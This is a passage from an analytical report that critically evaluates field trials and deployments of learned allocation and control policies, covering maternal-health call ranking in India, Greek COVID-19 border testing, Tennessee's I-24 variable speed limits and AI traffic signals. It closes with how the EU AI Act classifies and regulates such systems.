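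SAHELI did not rank women who had not listened to a message in the past six weeks, because their numbers might be wrong or out of service and because callers lost heart when nobody picked up. Ismail and colleagues heard other explanations for unanswered calls, such as the husband carrying the phone, poor coverage or no mobile credit. Poorer women are more likely to have these problems. A policy can therefore favour poor women on average and still completely neglect those who have no phone of their own.

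### From listening to health

Listening is a proxy for ARMMAN's goal of healthier mothers and babies. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) tested the link between the two in a randomised trial with 34,453 women who registered in late 2023. The intervention group was eligible for calls chosen by a newer version of SAHELI, and the control group got none. Interviewers who did not know which group each woman was in later surveyed 701 women from the intervention group and 850 from the control group.

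The paper highlights three improvements among the first two of its three cohorts. The share of women still taking calcium after delivery was 30.6% with calls and 24.4% without (p = 0.041). For iron, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.098). When asked for the baby's birth weight, 83.6% of the intervention group gave an answer scored as correct, against 76.6% of the control group (p = 0.008).

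This is weaker evidence of better health than it first appears. The paper's tables list 22 survey results. If the calls had no effect and the answers were independent, the chance of at least two p-values below 0.05 would be about 30%. None of the three results would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The third cohort showed no significant difference, which Dasgupta and colleagues attribute to its members listening more from the start.

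The paper presents the birth-weight question as a test of knowledge, but only answers of 2.5 (presumably kilograms) or more counted as correct. A mother who accurately reported a lighter baby would have scored zero. About 99% of both groups said they knew the weight, so the difference in scores might reflect heavier babies, which would be a more important result than better knowledge, or it might be chance.

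The two survey groups were also formed differently. The intervention group included only women who had answered the health worker's call, about 77% of those selected. Nobody had called the control women, so the researchers couldn't remove those who would not have answered. They matched women on their Whittle index, and everyone in the final comparison had answered the survey call, which reduces the imbalance but may not remove it.

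In their review, Verma and colleagues call the link to health behaviour confirmed, but "promising" seems more accurate. The control group got no calls, so the trial can't show that a learned ranking improves health more than making the same number of calls in order of enrolment.

That review also describes a trial of the newer ranking method, *decision-focused learning*. The older approach predicts each woman's behaviour as accurately as it can, then ranks the women. Decision-focused learning instead trains the predictions to produce a ranking that scores well in off-policy evaluation. As with the zone values in the theory section, a prediction error matters only if it changes the decision. The trial had three groups of 3,000 women, one for each method and one that received no calls, with 300 calls a week for each method's group. Compared with no calls, decision-focused learning prevented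 31% of engagement drops and the older approach prevented 10%.

### Choosing the hour of the call

A more modest use of learning is to decide when to call, so that every woman stays in the service. In *Learning to Call*, Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues (2025) tested this in Kilkari, the Indian government's message programme, with more than 10 million registered mothers. Kilkari normally picks call times at random and retries up to eight times. The new system learned which of seven time slots each woman preferred, partly by using data from women with similar habits.

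After three weeks in which everyone was called at random times, the learned policy chose the call times for one randomly selected group for two weeks. Women in that group picked up 46.3% of calls, against 44.8% in the other group. That group was already half a percentage point ahead before the policy began, so the improvement is closer to one point than 1.5. The reported p-value of 0.0006 is probably too small, because it is about what a test would give if it treated repeated calls to the same woman as independent.

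The trial's records also show that three weeks of data reveal little about one person. An off-policy estimate suggests that always calling each woman in the slot with her own best record so far would have produced a pick-up rate of 43.6%, lower than random calling.

### Border tests in Greece

In the summer of 2020, Greece used a system called Eva to decide which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that Eva tested about 17% of an estimated 41,830 households a day. Eva was a national system, but it gathered infection data only from the travellers it selected for testing, just as a city's building inspectors and police patrols find problems only in the places they check. The patrol model in the theory section shows how such a policy can end up checking only one place.

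In *Designing the Greek COVID-19 Testing System*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta say Eva had two goals, to find infected travellers without symptoms and to estimate infection rates reliably. Eva used a contextual bandit, like the DiDi system that holds matches. Its inputs were a traveller's country, region, age and gender, and recent results from similar travellers.

Finding cases today can conflict with learning which groups are riskiest. Suppose 3% of recent tests were positive in one group (150 of 5,000) and 2% in another (2 of 100). A policy designed only to find cases today would test the first group. But the second group has had so few tests that its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. Testing 100 more people from the second group instead of the first would find about one fewer case on present estimates, but may reveal that the second group is riskier. According to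 Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021), Eva deliberately tested some travellers from groups with limited data to prevent such blind spots.

Delays made the choice harder because Eva had to allocate whole batches of tests before earlier results came back. INFORMS's *Interpretable O.R. for High stakes Decisions* describes couriers taking samples twice a day from 40 entry points to central laboratories, with 32 laboratories processing them. If Eva had put an entire batch into whichever group last looked worst, it would have learned a lot about that group and nothing about the others. Penn Engineering's *Targeted COVID-19 Testing at the Greek Border* calls the method "nonstationary" and "batched", meaning that it allowed for changing infection rates and for allocating many tests at once.

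*Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (Vlachogiannis, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes Eva's design and performance. Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on ordinary epidemiological measures, such as a country's case rate. The second comparison is more useful to a government, because a government that had case rates would probably not test at random.

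Exemplars in Global Health explains that the researchers compared Eva with modelled alternatives, so neither figure comes from a randomised trial. This resembles the off-policy evaluation described earlier. Suppose 90% of travellers belong to a group with an infection rate of 0.2% and 10% to a group with a rate of 2%. Random testing would find 3.8 cases per 1,000 tests, while splitting the tests equally between the groups would find 11. The ratio between these two results depends on the 0.2% rate, which analysts can estimate only if the policy has tested enough low-risk travellers. Exploration therefore also lets analysts evaluate the system afterwards.

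### What an ambulance trial would need

Results for the ambulance-positioning policies in Nashville and the complaint-sorting policies in New York, described in the sections on simulation, come only from simulations and past records. The trials in India and Greece are poor substitutes for live trials of these policies, because staff who miss a call to a mother can phone her the next week, but they can't undo the delay when an ambulance arrives late.

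A live ambulance trial could alternate between policies, as ride-hailing companies do. The Nashville simulation had about 173 calls a day and improved response times by 5 to 13 seconds. If response times have a standard deviation of three minutes, an ordinary trial would need about five weeks to have a good chance of detecting a 13-second improvement, and about eight months for a 5-second one. Effects carrying over from one period to the next would lengthen both trials.

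Deaths would be far harder to study. If 1% of calls are cardiac arrests and 10% of those patients survive, detecting a fall in survival to 9% would take more than 40 years in a city of that size. A live trial could show whether ambulances arrive sooner or later on average, but researchers would have to estimate the effect on deaths from medical evidence about delay or from trials across many cities.

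### Oversight and changing conditions

ARMMAN's service leaves some control with people. Staff call everyone on the weekly list, but they decide what to say and can arrange a better time for the automated messages. They can also stop the messages, which matters when a woman is still receiving them after a miscarriage or the loss of a child. A woman who isn't ranked high enough to be on the list can request a call by ringing a number and hanging up. In the 2021 trial, requested calls were less than a tenth as common as those ARMMAN initiated. Ismail and colleagues found that many women struggled with a similar phone procedure for leaving the programme, so this safeguard is probably weakest for women with the least phone experience.

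SAHELI's developers reported gains separately for subgroups based on earlier listening and stage of pregnancy. Researchers in the Kilkari trial had no social or demographic data, which protected privacy but prevented them from checking whether poorer women benefited equally.

Eva used recent test results to follow changes in infection rates. SAHELI tracked each woman's listening weekly, but its estimates of how women respond to calls came from earlier studies. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) describes a January 2022 trial that used training data from April 2021, and a May 2022 trial that used data from January. Retraining like this keeps the data fairly recent, although an earlier policy may have selected the women in those data.

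Verma, Singh and colleagues also found sudden spikes and dips in the records, which they traced to events such as network outages. They removed any group whose average engagement changed by more than 20% within a week. This keeps technical faults out of the training data, but it could also remove real changes in engagement, such as those caused by a flood that displaces families.

The reports on the 2021 trial and the Kilkari trial give fixed trial lengths but no rule for stopping early if women did worse. This omission matters less for phone calls than it would for ambulances, but it still matters because Kilkari can drop a woman who listens to less than a quarter of her messages for six weeks in a row. If a policy kept calling her at bad times, she could lose the service.

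### When learning means withholding a service

One argument for exploration is that calls are scarce. With 1,000 calls for 200,000 women, nearly everyone goes without in any given week, and choosing some recipients at random does not reduce the number of calls. It is also not obvious in advance that the people left out lose anything, since round-robin calls in the 2021 trial had no detectable benefit. Exploration can also help the people a policy neglects, by showing whether calls work better for women like C than the estimates suggest.

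Choosing some recipients at random can reduce the benefit only slightly. Suppose ARMMAN gave 50 of its 1,000 weekly calls to women chosen at random, and these calls worked as well as the round-robin calls in 2021. Each week's calls would then produce about 378 extra weeks of listening instead of 395, a loss of 4%. The programme would also gain 2,600 records a year that don't depend on the ranking.

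The objection is that a particular woman goes without the service, and she may need it more than the programme needs the data. This objection is stronger once there is evidence of a benefit. SAHELI's developers kept a holdout group without calls, with ethical approval, after the 2021 trial had already favoured calling. They could argue that the same number of calls went to other women, but this defence works only if staff make those calls. With Eva, part of the risk fell on people outside the experiment, since a test used for exploration might otherwise have caught an infected traveller who went on to infect someone else.

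The trials also differed in consent and ethical review. Women in the 2021 trial had agreed to receive messages and calls. The health-behaviour trial was publicly registered and had approval from an ethics board and verbal consent from participants. The Kilkari researchers considered ethical approval unnecessary because their trial was an improvement to an existing programme. That reasoning is easier to accept there, where random calling was already the normal service, than in a trial where randomisation takes away something people would otherwise receive. The label "programme improvement" does not by itself show that approval is unnecessary, because a city could also apply it to a trial that moves ambulances.

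An ambulance service could limit the risk by randomising only between nearly equal options, as suggested earlier for crews, but it would then learn little about the districts it covers worst. It could learn about those districts by adding an ambulance there for a trial period instead of moving one from elsewhere.

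## Observation of learned control on public roads

Since March 2024, a learned policy has set the speed limits displayed above Interstate 24, a highway southeast of Nashville, Tennessee. Speed limits aren't a limited resource, so the system is similar to an allocation policy but isn't strictly one. It is still useful evidence because it makes the same kind of repeated decision for thousands of people at once and its public record is unusually complete.

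The 17-mile stretch carries about 160,000 vehicles a day, and the morning rush brings waves of stop-and-go traffic. A driver travelling at 70 miles per hour (mph) can suddenly meet a queue that is barely moving. Signs roughly every half mile show lower limits so drivers slow down before they reach the queue. Every 30 seconds, the system chooses 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for each sign.

### From eight simulated signs to 67 real ones

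Researchers at Vanderbilt University developed the policy for the Tennessee Department of Transportation. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a single policy that all the speed-limit signs share. For each sign, the policy receives the speed and density of traffic at two nearby sensors and the limit already chosen for the next sign ahead. The reward penalises high limits in congestion and favours gradual reductions towards a queue and high limits on a clear road. It does not include crashes, and uses gradual reductions as a proxy for safety.

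The researchers trained the policy on a simulated seven-mile stretch with eight signs. Traffic from a busy ramp merged onto a four-lane road that was crowded for the first hour and half as busy during the second, so a queue formed and then cleared. The researchers assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, although each driver who slows down also holds up others behind.

The trained policy then ran on a simulated copy of the full 17-mile westbound stretch, with 34 signs, several bottlenecks and varying shares of drivers who obeyed the signs. Traffic flowed better and speeds varied less than under the rule-based controller first used on the real road.

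From 1 January to 8 March 2024, the policy ran in an open-loop test on live sensor data. When the researchers noticed unwanted behaviour, they adjusted the mask and guards and ran the test again. The policy took control of all 67 signs on 8 March 2024. Each software version also goes through about a month of monitoring on live data at Vanderbilt. Staff then connect it to the state's traffic-management software for acceptance tests, which check its responses against a list. The team had put 16 releases through this process by December 2024.

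*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that real sensor readings differed more from simulated ones than they varied from day to day. The sensors also reported every 30 seconds, whereas training had assumed every minute. The paper calls the policy robust to these differences because the guards seldom had to correct it. The low number of corrections is evidence that the policy kept within the guards' rules, but it could have done so and still chosen poor speed limits.

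Public accounts differ on whether the policy is still learning. The researchers describe deploying a policy trained in simulation, but the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) describes the wider system as now learning from real traffic. If the policy kept changing, a month of tests on one version would be weaker evidence of how it behaves.

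### The mask and the guards

The system sets speed limits one sign at a time, working backwards from the sign that drivers reach last. An action mask enforces a federal rule that limits warning of a slowdown may fall by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next. If the next sign ahead shows 40, the mask removes 60 and 70, and the policy chooses among 30, 40 and 50. Drivers approaching a queue therefore see 70, 60, 50, 40.

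A speed-matching guard keeps the policy's most extreme choices close to the speed of traffic, because the operators wanted limits they could explain to drivers. If the policy picks 30 mph when traffic is moving at 44, the guard rounds the actual speed up and displays 50, or displays 40 if the next sign ahead shows 30. It also rounds up the actual speed when the policy picks 70 on a crowded road. Choices of 40, 50 and 60 pass unchanged, so the guard would not stop a sign from showing 40 to traffic moving freely at 65.

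Another guard enforces local maximums. If the policy picks 70 where the legal limit is 55, the sign shows 55. Operators can also lower the maximum during roadworks.

The last guard removes brief rises in the speed limit along the road. If drivers would pass signs showing 30, 60 and then 50, it lowers the middle one to 50, following the formula in the 2025 paper. The 2024 formula would lower it to 30, so an engineer copying the design should check the published code. The state's software then checks all the limits again before displaying them.

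These rules depend on the same sensors as the policy. If a sensor reported an empty road during a jam, the policy would probably choose 70 and the speed-matching guard would allow it.

### How often the policy was in control

Zhang and colleagues report that the policy operates up to 98% of the time and that guards override it the rest of the time. This figure excludes signs with a lower local limit. The table gives the share of decisions that no guard changed, based on 34 million decisions between March and September 2024.

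| Signs counted | Westbound, all day | Westbound, morning peak | Eastbound, all day | Eastbound, afternoon peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 67 signs | 81.3% | 78.4% | 87.4% | 84.4% |
| Only signs with a 70 mph maximum | 98.4% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 86.5% |

Most of the difference comes from the local-maximum guard. On a clear road, the policy picks 70 for every sign, including those where the limit is 55, and the guard corrects it every 30 seconds. The researchers expected this because they had trained one policy for all the signs. Leaving out the signs with lower limits is reasonable when judging how often the policy misreads traffic, but not when describing how often the policy, rather than a guard, sets the displayed speed. Across all 67 signs, guards change about 30,000 of the roughly 193,000 decisions made each day.

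Even for the remaining signs, the 98% figure is inflated by easy periods. At three in the morning, for example, a sign that always showed 70 would seldom need correcting. In the eastbound afternoon peak, guards changed 13.5% of decisions. The figures also include every choice the policy made after the mask had removed its other options, so they don't show how often it would have broken the 10 mph rule without the mask.

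The location of the corrections is somewhat reassuring. In the morning peak that Zhang and colleagues examined, the masked policy lowered speed limits smoothly as drivers approached a jam, where they most need a warning. The guards were needed mainly between jams and where traffic was speeding up again. Over the first seven weeks, they left 81.3% of westbound decisions and 87.3% of eastbound ones unchanged, almost exactly the same shares as over six months, so there was no sign that the policy was becoming less suited to the road.

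### Warnings compared with the old rules

The best evidence that learning itself improved the system comes from comparing the learned policy's warnings with those of the old rule-based controller. For 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, the researchers fed both the same sensor data while the learned policy controlled the signs and the old controller ran in the background. They then used data from 276 cameras, which track individual vehicles along 4.2 miles of the corridor, to reconstruct what drivers would have met after each sign.

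A warning counted as successful if a sign showed 30 before a stretch where the driver's speed fell below 30. The learned policy gave 88.6% of the necessary warnings and the old rules gave 74.4%, with false warning rates of 1.6% and 1.7%. The test compared both controllers on the same traffic at the same moments, so weather and roadworks can't explain the gap. But it covered only seven westbound signs in the morning, and it measured whether the signs were right, not whether drivers slowed down.

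When Zhang and colleagues evaluated the policy using the same roadside radar it relied on for its decisions, it appeared to miss 2% of the necessary warnings. More detailed camera data put the figure at 11.4%. A city that checks a controller only against the controller's own sensors could also underestimate how many warnings it misses.

The policy also responded to unexpected jams in less than a minute on average, compared with just over two minutes for the old rules and more than nine for a report to reach the traffic centre's database. Some staff there began treating an unusual drop in the displayed limits as a sign of a crash and checking nearby cameras.

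### The crash figures

Published figures for the change in crashes measure different things. The last column shows how much of each "after" period the learned policy was in control.

| Reported change | What it measures | Before | After | Learned policy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% fall | Described as the crash rate | 20 June 2022 to 19 June 2023 | 20 June 2023 to 19 June 2024 | 28% |
| 14% fall | Crashes while signs were showing reduced limits | Same | Same | 28% |
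| 7% fall | Primary crashes per year | January 2021 to 19 June 2023 | 20 June 2023 to December 2024 | 53% |
| 2% fall | All crashes per year, used to estimate the project's benefits | January 2021 to June 2023 | July 2023 to June 2024 | 31% |

The 26% appears in the abstract and introduction of the 2025 paper, but the paper's results do not show a fall that large. Crashes fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month (14%) while signs were active, meaning they showed less than the maximum limit, and rose from 23.6 to 26.5 a month (12%) while signs were inactive. The 26% is apparently the sum of these two percentages. Total crashes barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month.

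The larger number has a reasonable argument behind it. If crashes at active signs had risen by 12% like the others, there would have been 20.7 a month, and the actual figure of 15.8 is 24% lower. Traffic also grew by 6.6%, so a flat total means fewer crashes per vehicle. But the 20.7 is an estimate of what would have happened without the signs, and it assumes that crashes in jams and on clear roads would have followed the same trend.

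The division into active and inactive signs may be misleading. No signs were operating in the first year, so the researchers ran old sensor data through the algorithm to work out when they would have been active. For the second year they used the real logs, which cover both the old rules and the learned policy. If the logs classed a few crashes as inactive that the reconstruction would have classed as active, the figure for active signs would fall and the figure for inactive signs would rise, even with no change in safety. Reclassifying fewer than three crashes a month would produce the whole pattern.

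Chance could also explain the 14% fall in crashes, from about 221 in one year to 190 in the next. If crashes occur independently, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. But secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash, fell by half, from 7.2 to 3.6 a month, and chance alone would very rarely produce that. Faster warnings are a plausible cause, but so is anything else that shortened queues after a crash.

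The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) says in its headline that the system reduced crashes on the corridor by 14%. Its findings correctly limit that figure to times when the signs were active.

All these totals depend on incomplete records. Over about five months, the traffic centre recorded 56% of the crashes that the cameras detected, and the database of police reports contained 45%. More than a third appeared in neither. The new system helped the traffic centre notice more incidents, which would tend to raise its later crash counts.

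### Serious injuries and the phases of the launch

The Tennessee Department of Transportation also compared each phase of the launch with the same months in earlier years.

| Phase | Primary crashes, earlier years | Primary crashes, this phase | Change | Serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New signs, before the decision software launched (June to September 2023) | 448 | 369 | −18% | 6 to 4 |
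| Rule-based software (September 2023 to February 2024) | 827 | 822 | −1% | 14 to 17 |
| Learned policy (March to December 2024) | 1,528 | 1,283 | −16% | 27 to 30 |

The difference between 1% and 16% may not be due to learning, because the largest fall came in the summer before either version of the decision software launched. The rule-based phase also covered autumn and winter, while the learned phase included spring and summer. Comparing each phase with its own season removes ordinary seasonal differences, but not the effects of an unusually wet winter.

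Serious-injury crashes rose by three (11%) under the learned policy, which could easily be chance, and fatal crashes fell from nine to eight. The estimated cost of crashes rose by 14%, or about $32 million. The department attributes this increase mainly to serious injuries, but at its own values, three more serious-injury crashes cost less than $4 million, and one fewer fatal crash saves $13 million. The cost figure is therefore weak evidence of harm, and it needs an explanation before the department uses it to assess the policy.

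Average westbound travel time rose from 21.9 to 23.5 minutes in the learned phase. Traffic grew by about 8% between 2022 and 2023, so the signs may have prevented a larger rise, but they may also have contributed to the rise by slowing drivers down.

### Everything else that changed

A before-and-after study can credit a new system with the effects of other changes made at the same time, and much else changed on this corridor. An earlier phase of the project added emergency pull-offs, longer ramp lanes and better traffic signals on nearby roads. In June 2023 the state switched on the variable limits and overhead signals that close individual lanes. Agencies also began coordinating better after crashes. The average time to clear an incident was already 20% shorter that summer, before the learned policy took control.

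The baseline period was also unusual. Traffic in 2021 was still recovering from the pandemic, and drivers lost less than half as many hours to delay as in 2022. Including that year probably makes the baseline look safer than usual. Construction delays for the new signs and sensors lasted into early 2023, and roadworks may have made the baseline look less safe. The 7% comparison also covers three springs and two autumns before the launch, but one spring and two autumns after it.

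To estimate the benefit, the department compared Interstate 24 with parts of two nearby highways, Interstates 65 and 40. This is a better method because all three roads experienced the same regional growth and much of the same weather. Crashes fell by 2% on Interstate 24 and rose by 13% on the other two combined, a gap of 15 percentage points. However, crashes rose by roughly 19% on one comparison road and 9% on the other, a difference of about 10 points, so part of the 15-point gap could be ordinary variation between highways.

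The estimated benefits are even more sensitive to small numbers. The department values the crashes prevented at $29.8 million a year, and $13.2 million of this comes from avoiding one fatal crash. That one crash is based on a drop from 8.8 fatal crashes a year (22 in two and a half years) to eight in the following year.

The people who assessed the system were also involved in it. The consultancy Stantec carried out the state's evaluation and helped manage the project. Vanderbilt built the policy and analysed the crashes at active signs. Four traffic centre staff gave interviews and were enthusiastic about the new signs. Only one answered questions about the decision software, and those questions covered the rule-based phase.

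### Testing the learning separately

None of these comparisons separates the effect of the learned policy from the effect of having variable limits at all. The department preferred not to switch the system off once it was live, because drivers might lose a benefit. That rules out a comparison with fixed limits, but the state could still compare the two controllers by choosing one at random each day. The old rules already ran in the background in June 2024, and drivers would receive warnings under either controller.

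Such a trial would resemble the switchback experiments on ride-hailing platforms, with less carryover because queues usually clear overnight. At about 140 recorded crashes a month, detecting a 10% difference would take around 20 months. If researchers counted only crashes at active signs, about 16 a month, it would take around 15 years. They could use the cameras to detect effects on hard braking and sudden differences in speed sooner, because these occur every day.

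Later before-and-after comparisons may be even harder, because construction on the same stretch of Interstate 24 would change both traffic and crashes. *TDOT and DriveTN Advance Concession Agreement for I-24 Southeast Choice Lanes* (2026), from the local radio station The Duck, reports that in September 2026 the state and a private company reached commercial close on a project to build new lanes on the interstate.

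### Traffic signals in Manchester and Cambridge

Greater Manchester is one of the few places where reinforcement learning is known to have controlled live traffic signals. VivaCity, which developed the Smart Junctions system with the region's transport authority, says the system uses reinforcement learning. Traffic Technology Today (2020) reports that VivaCity's sensors distinguish types of road user, so the signals can give priority to people walking or cycling.

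The published gains are Vivacity's own figures. *Vivacity’s Smart Junctions Journey for Traffic Signals*, in Future Transport News, reports that real-world trials shortened journeys through a junction by 23% on average. A later article in Highways News, *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, gives early results of 30% shorter journeys on key routes while the system was in control. These headline results cover journey times, not crashes or pedestrian waiting times.

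A pilot of Smart Junctions in Cambridge compared it with a stronger baseline, a recently recalibrated version of MOVA, which is a British system that adapts signals to traffic. Motor traffic had similar journey times under both, according to VivaCity's chief executive, quoted by the local digital programme Connecting Cambridgeshire. This suggests that some of the gains elsewhere may have come from replacing poorly tuned signals. In simulation, *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* found less delay under learned control than under a well-tuned actuated controller, but the Cambridge result is a reason not to assume the same on real streets.

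The chief executive also said the system detected pedestrians and cyclists better than traditional equipment. Better detection could let the system serve them sooner, but it does not show that they wait less.

### Other signals described as AI

Many recent projects use the label "AI" without saying how the system makes decisions. In Beijing's Chaoyang district, 62 junctions have adopted a new control system since June 2026. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) describes five software agents that coordinate, diagnose, optimise, control and evaluate the signals. Delay at the main junctions fell by at least 15% on average, and stops on main roads fell by 25.2%. Off-peak drivers making a round trip on one road with 58 signals stopped seven or eight times instead of 18 or 19, a fall of about 60%. Results from a favourable time of day can therefore greatly overstate the average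 improvement.

A different system runs 19 junctions in the city's Haidian district. According to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026), a large model analyses traffic and produces about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds. At a busy junction it can lengthen a green light by up to 15 seconds. Average speeds rose by about 21% at 13 of the junctions. The article contrasts the system with fixed timings, which are an easy baseline to beat.

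San Anselmo, California, has used an AI-based controller at one busy junction since August 2025. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) explains that the controller simulates traffic up to ten times a second and picks the best of the permitted signal plans. Searching through simulated outcomes this way does not require a learned policy. The system tracks pedestrians, but the only reported result is that time spent in traffic fell by about 30%.

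| Place | Known to be reinforcement learning? | Who measured the result? | Crashes or pedestrian waits in the reported results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Manchester | Yes, according to the developer | The developer | Neither |
| Cambridge | Probably, since it is the same product | The developer's chief executive gave the result | Neither, only better detection of pedestrians |
| Beijing, Chaoyang | No | Not named | Neither |
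| Beijing, Haidian | No | Not named | Neither |
| San Anselmo | No, the description suggests simulation and search | Not named | Neither |

These results show that signals described as AI can reduce delays for drivers on real streets. But they are poor evidence about the safety of reinforcement learning, because most of the systems may not use it and the reported figures leave out the people most likely to be hurt at a junction. The policy in the Manchester simulation that almost never let pedestrians cross would have counted as a success if judged by vehicle delay alone.

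*Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm* (Wang, Severino and colleagues, 2022) reports a small trial in Chattanooga, Tennessee, of a controller that relies on a traffic model instead of a learned policy. The controller ran four junctions for two hours around midday on four days in June 2021. Engineers watched through cameras and restored the old timings after each session. Traffic was still changing after the pandemic, so the researchers compared the trial only with the weeks immediately before and after it. This design is better than a single before-and-after comparison because, if delays fall during such a trial and rise again afterwards, a gradual change in traffic is a less likely explanation. Eight hours is far too short to learn anything about crashes, but a city could repeat the same on-and-off pattern for months and record pedestrian waits as well.

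## Documents: what public bodies must test and disclose

Laws and public registers could fill the gaps in vendors' reports by requiring someone to run safety tests and publish the results. So far they do this only partly. The European Union has the most detailed rules, but they won't apply to city systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

### When the AI Act covers a traffic light

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on AI systems that it classifies as *high-risk*, including those used as safety components in managing road traffic. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, keeps two definitions of a safety component. The first covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the second covers components whose failure would endanger them. Software meant solely to optimise performance or make a service more efficient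 does not meet the first definition.

A signal policy trained to cut delay does not fit this scheme neatly. Its developer can truthfully call it an optimiser, so its classification depends only on whether its failure would endanger anyone. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) concludes that failure would do so for a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights, which makes the system high-risk. A platform that only analyses traffic, without triggering any change, is not high-risk. For another signal controller on its high-risk list, the draft includes gridlock and obstructed ambulances among the possible results of a malfunction.

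But the draft also excludes components that only optimise infrastructure, and under it assessors should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A vendor could argue that the policy is not a safety component because separate hardware already prevents conflicting traffic streams from getting a green light at the same time. That argument is strong for collisions between crossing streams but weak for an ambulance trapped in traffic, which the hardware does not prevent. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that the guidelines will not be legally binding. The draft also came out two months before the amended definition became law.

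The draft sets a further condition for road traffic systems, which are high-risk only if the national government has designated the road authority or operator using them as a critical entity. The same software could therefore be high-risk in one city and not in another. An operator does not have to tell its supplier that it has this status, though it can demand compliance in its procurement documents. Residents may be unable to find out which rules apply to their junction.

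The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes, without that condition, systems that dispatch emergency services or set priorities among calls. It is less clear whether the list covers systems that position ambulances. The draft counts a wildfire system as high-risk if it clearly recommends where to send staff, but exempts one that only prepares information for a commander who evaluates it and decides. By analogy, a policy that picks where ambulances wait, like the one simulated for Nashville, would probably be high-risk, while a map of expected calls probably would not. Having a person approve each move doesn't by itself change the classification.

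The employment rules are the relevant ones for ride and delivery platforms. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives the example of allocating shifts by past punctuality, and ADVANT Nctm reports that the draft may extend these rules to platform workers. The table applies the draft to the kinds of policy discussed so far, and entries marked "probably" are inferences.

| Policy | High-risk under the draft? | Deciding point |
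|---|---|---|
| Changes traffic lights | Yes, for some operators | Whether the operator is a designated critical entity |
| Analyses traffic without changing signals | No | It triggers no change |
| Dispatches ambulances | Yes | The Act lists this use |
| Matches drivers to trips by location alone | Probably not | It does not judge the driver |
| Matches drivers to trips by their past performance | Probably | It allocates work by individual behaviour |
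| Sorts complaints about unsafe buildings | Probably not | No listed use clearly covers it |

Passengers gain little from the employment rules. A dispatch policy that leaves one district waiting every evening would not become high-risk for that reason.

### Testing duties and their dates

Article 9 of the AI Act requires developers to test a high-risk system before release, against measures and thresholds that they set in advance. A signal developer might require that no approach wait more than three minutes in 99% of simulated hours. The Act does not specify the threshold or the traffic to simulate, so a developer could test only demand that resembles the training data, as several of the simulation studies did.

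Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and robustness. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must also reduce the risk that biased outputs distort its later inputs. This risk is a form of the policy-made data problem. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee, override and safely stop the system. Once the system is in use, the developer must follow a monitoring plan and the operator must watch how it performs. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* notes that the 2026 changes postponed the deadlines but did not alter these duties.

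Technical standards are supposed to turn such general duties into specific tests, and a developer that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an October 2026 update, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on how developers manage quality, and are still working on the rest. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first of these duties take effect, to publish guidance on monitoring plans. Its template for the plans will be voluntary.

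Developers of signal and dispatch policies will normally certify their own work, because biometric systems are currently the only high-risk uses listed in the Act that come under its arrangements for outside assessment. A European Union amendment now lets developers and operators process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect harmful bias, even in systems that are not high-risk. It does not require this check for lower-risk systems, so an inspection department could still choose not to check whether its policy neglects some groups.

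The duties for road traffic, emergency dispatch and employment apply from 2 December 2027, instead of the originally planned 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Private platforms' existing systems have no such deadline. A city that installs a signal policy in November 2027 could therefore run it for two years and nine months before the high-risk rules apply.

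The exemption covers every copy of an existing model, including copies sold later, as long as the design stays the same. A company that retrains a learned policy every week keeps the same network but changes its weights, and therefore its decisions. If regulators do not count retraining as a design change, the policy could behave quite differently in 2029 and still be exempt.

### What registers disclose

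The AI Act requires developers to enter most of the listed high-risk systems in an EU database, but systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers. Article 27 requires a public body to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights, including which groups it might harm, before using it to dispatch ambulances, but a road authority does not have to do this for traffic signals. This exception matters because a signal policy can neglect pedestrians or a side road for months without causing a crash.

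A developer that concludes its system falls within a listed use but poses no significant risk must still register it and document its reasons. The 2026 amendment shortened the register entry, and the full assessment goes only to authorities that request it. A developer that considers its signal software a pure optimiser, and therefore outside the listed use, would not have to register it.

Under the United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish a description of an algorithmic tool, its data, its risks and the role of staff. The standard is compulsory for central government departments but not for local bodies such as Transport for Greater Manchester. Amsterdam runs a city register with similar headings. The absence of a learned policy from either set of records is weak evidence that none is in use, because some bodies don't have to report and a description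 may not identify the learning method.

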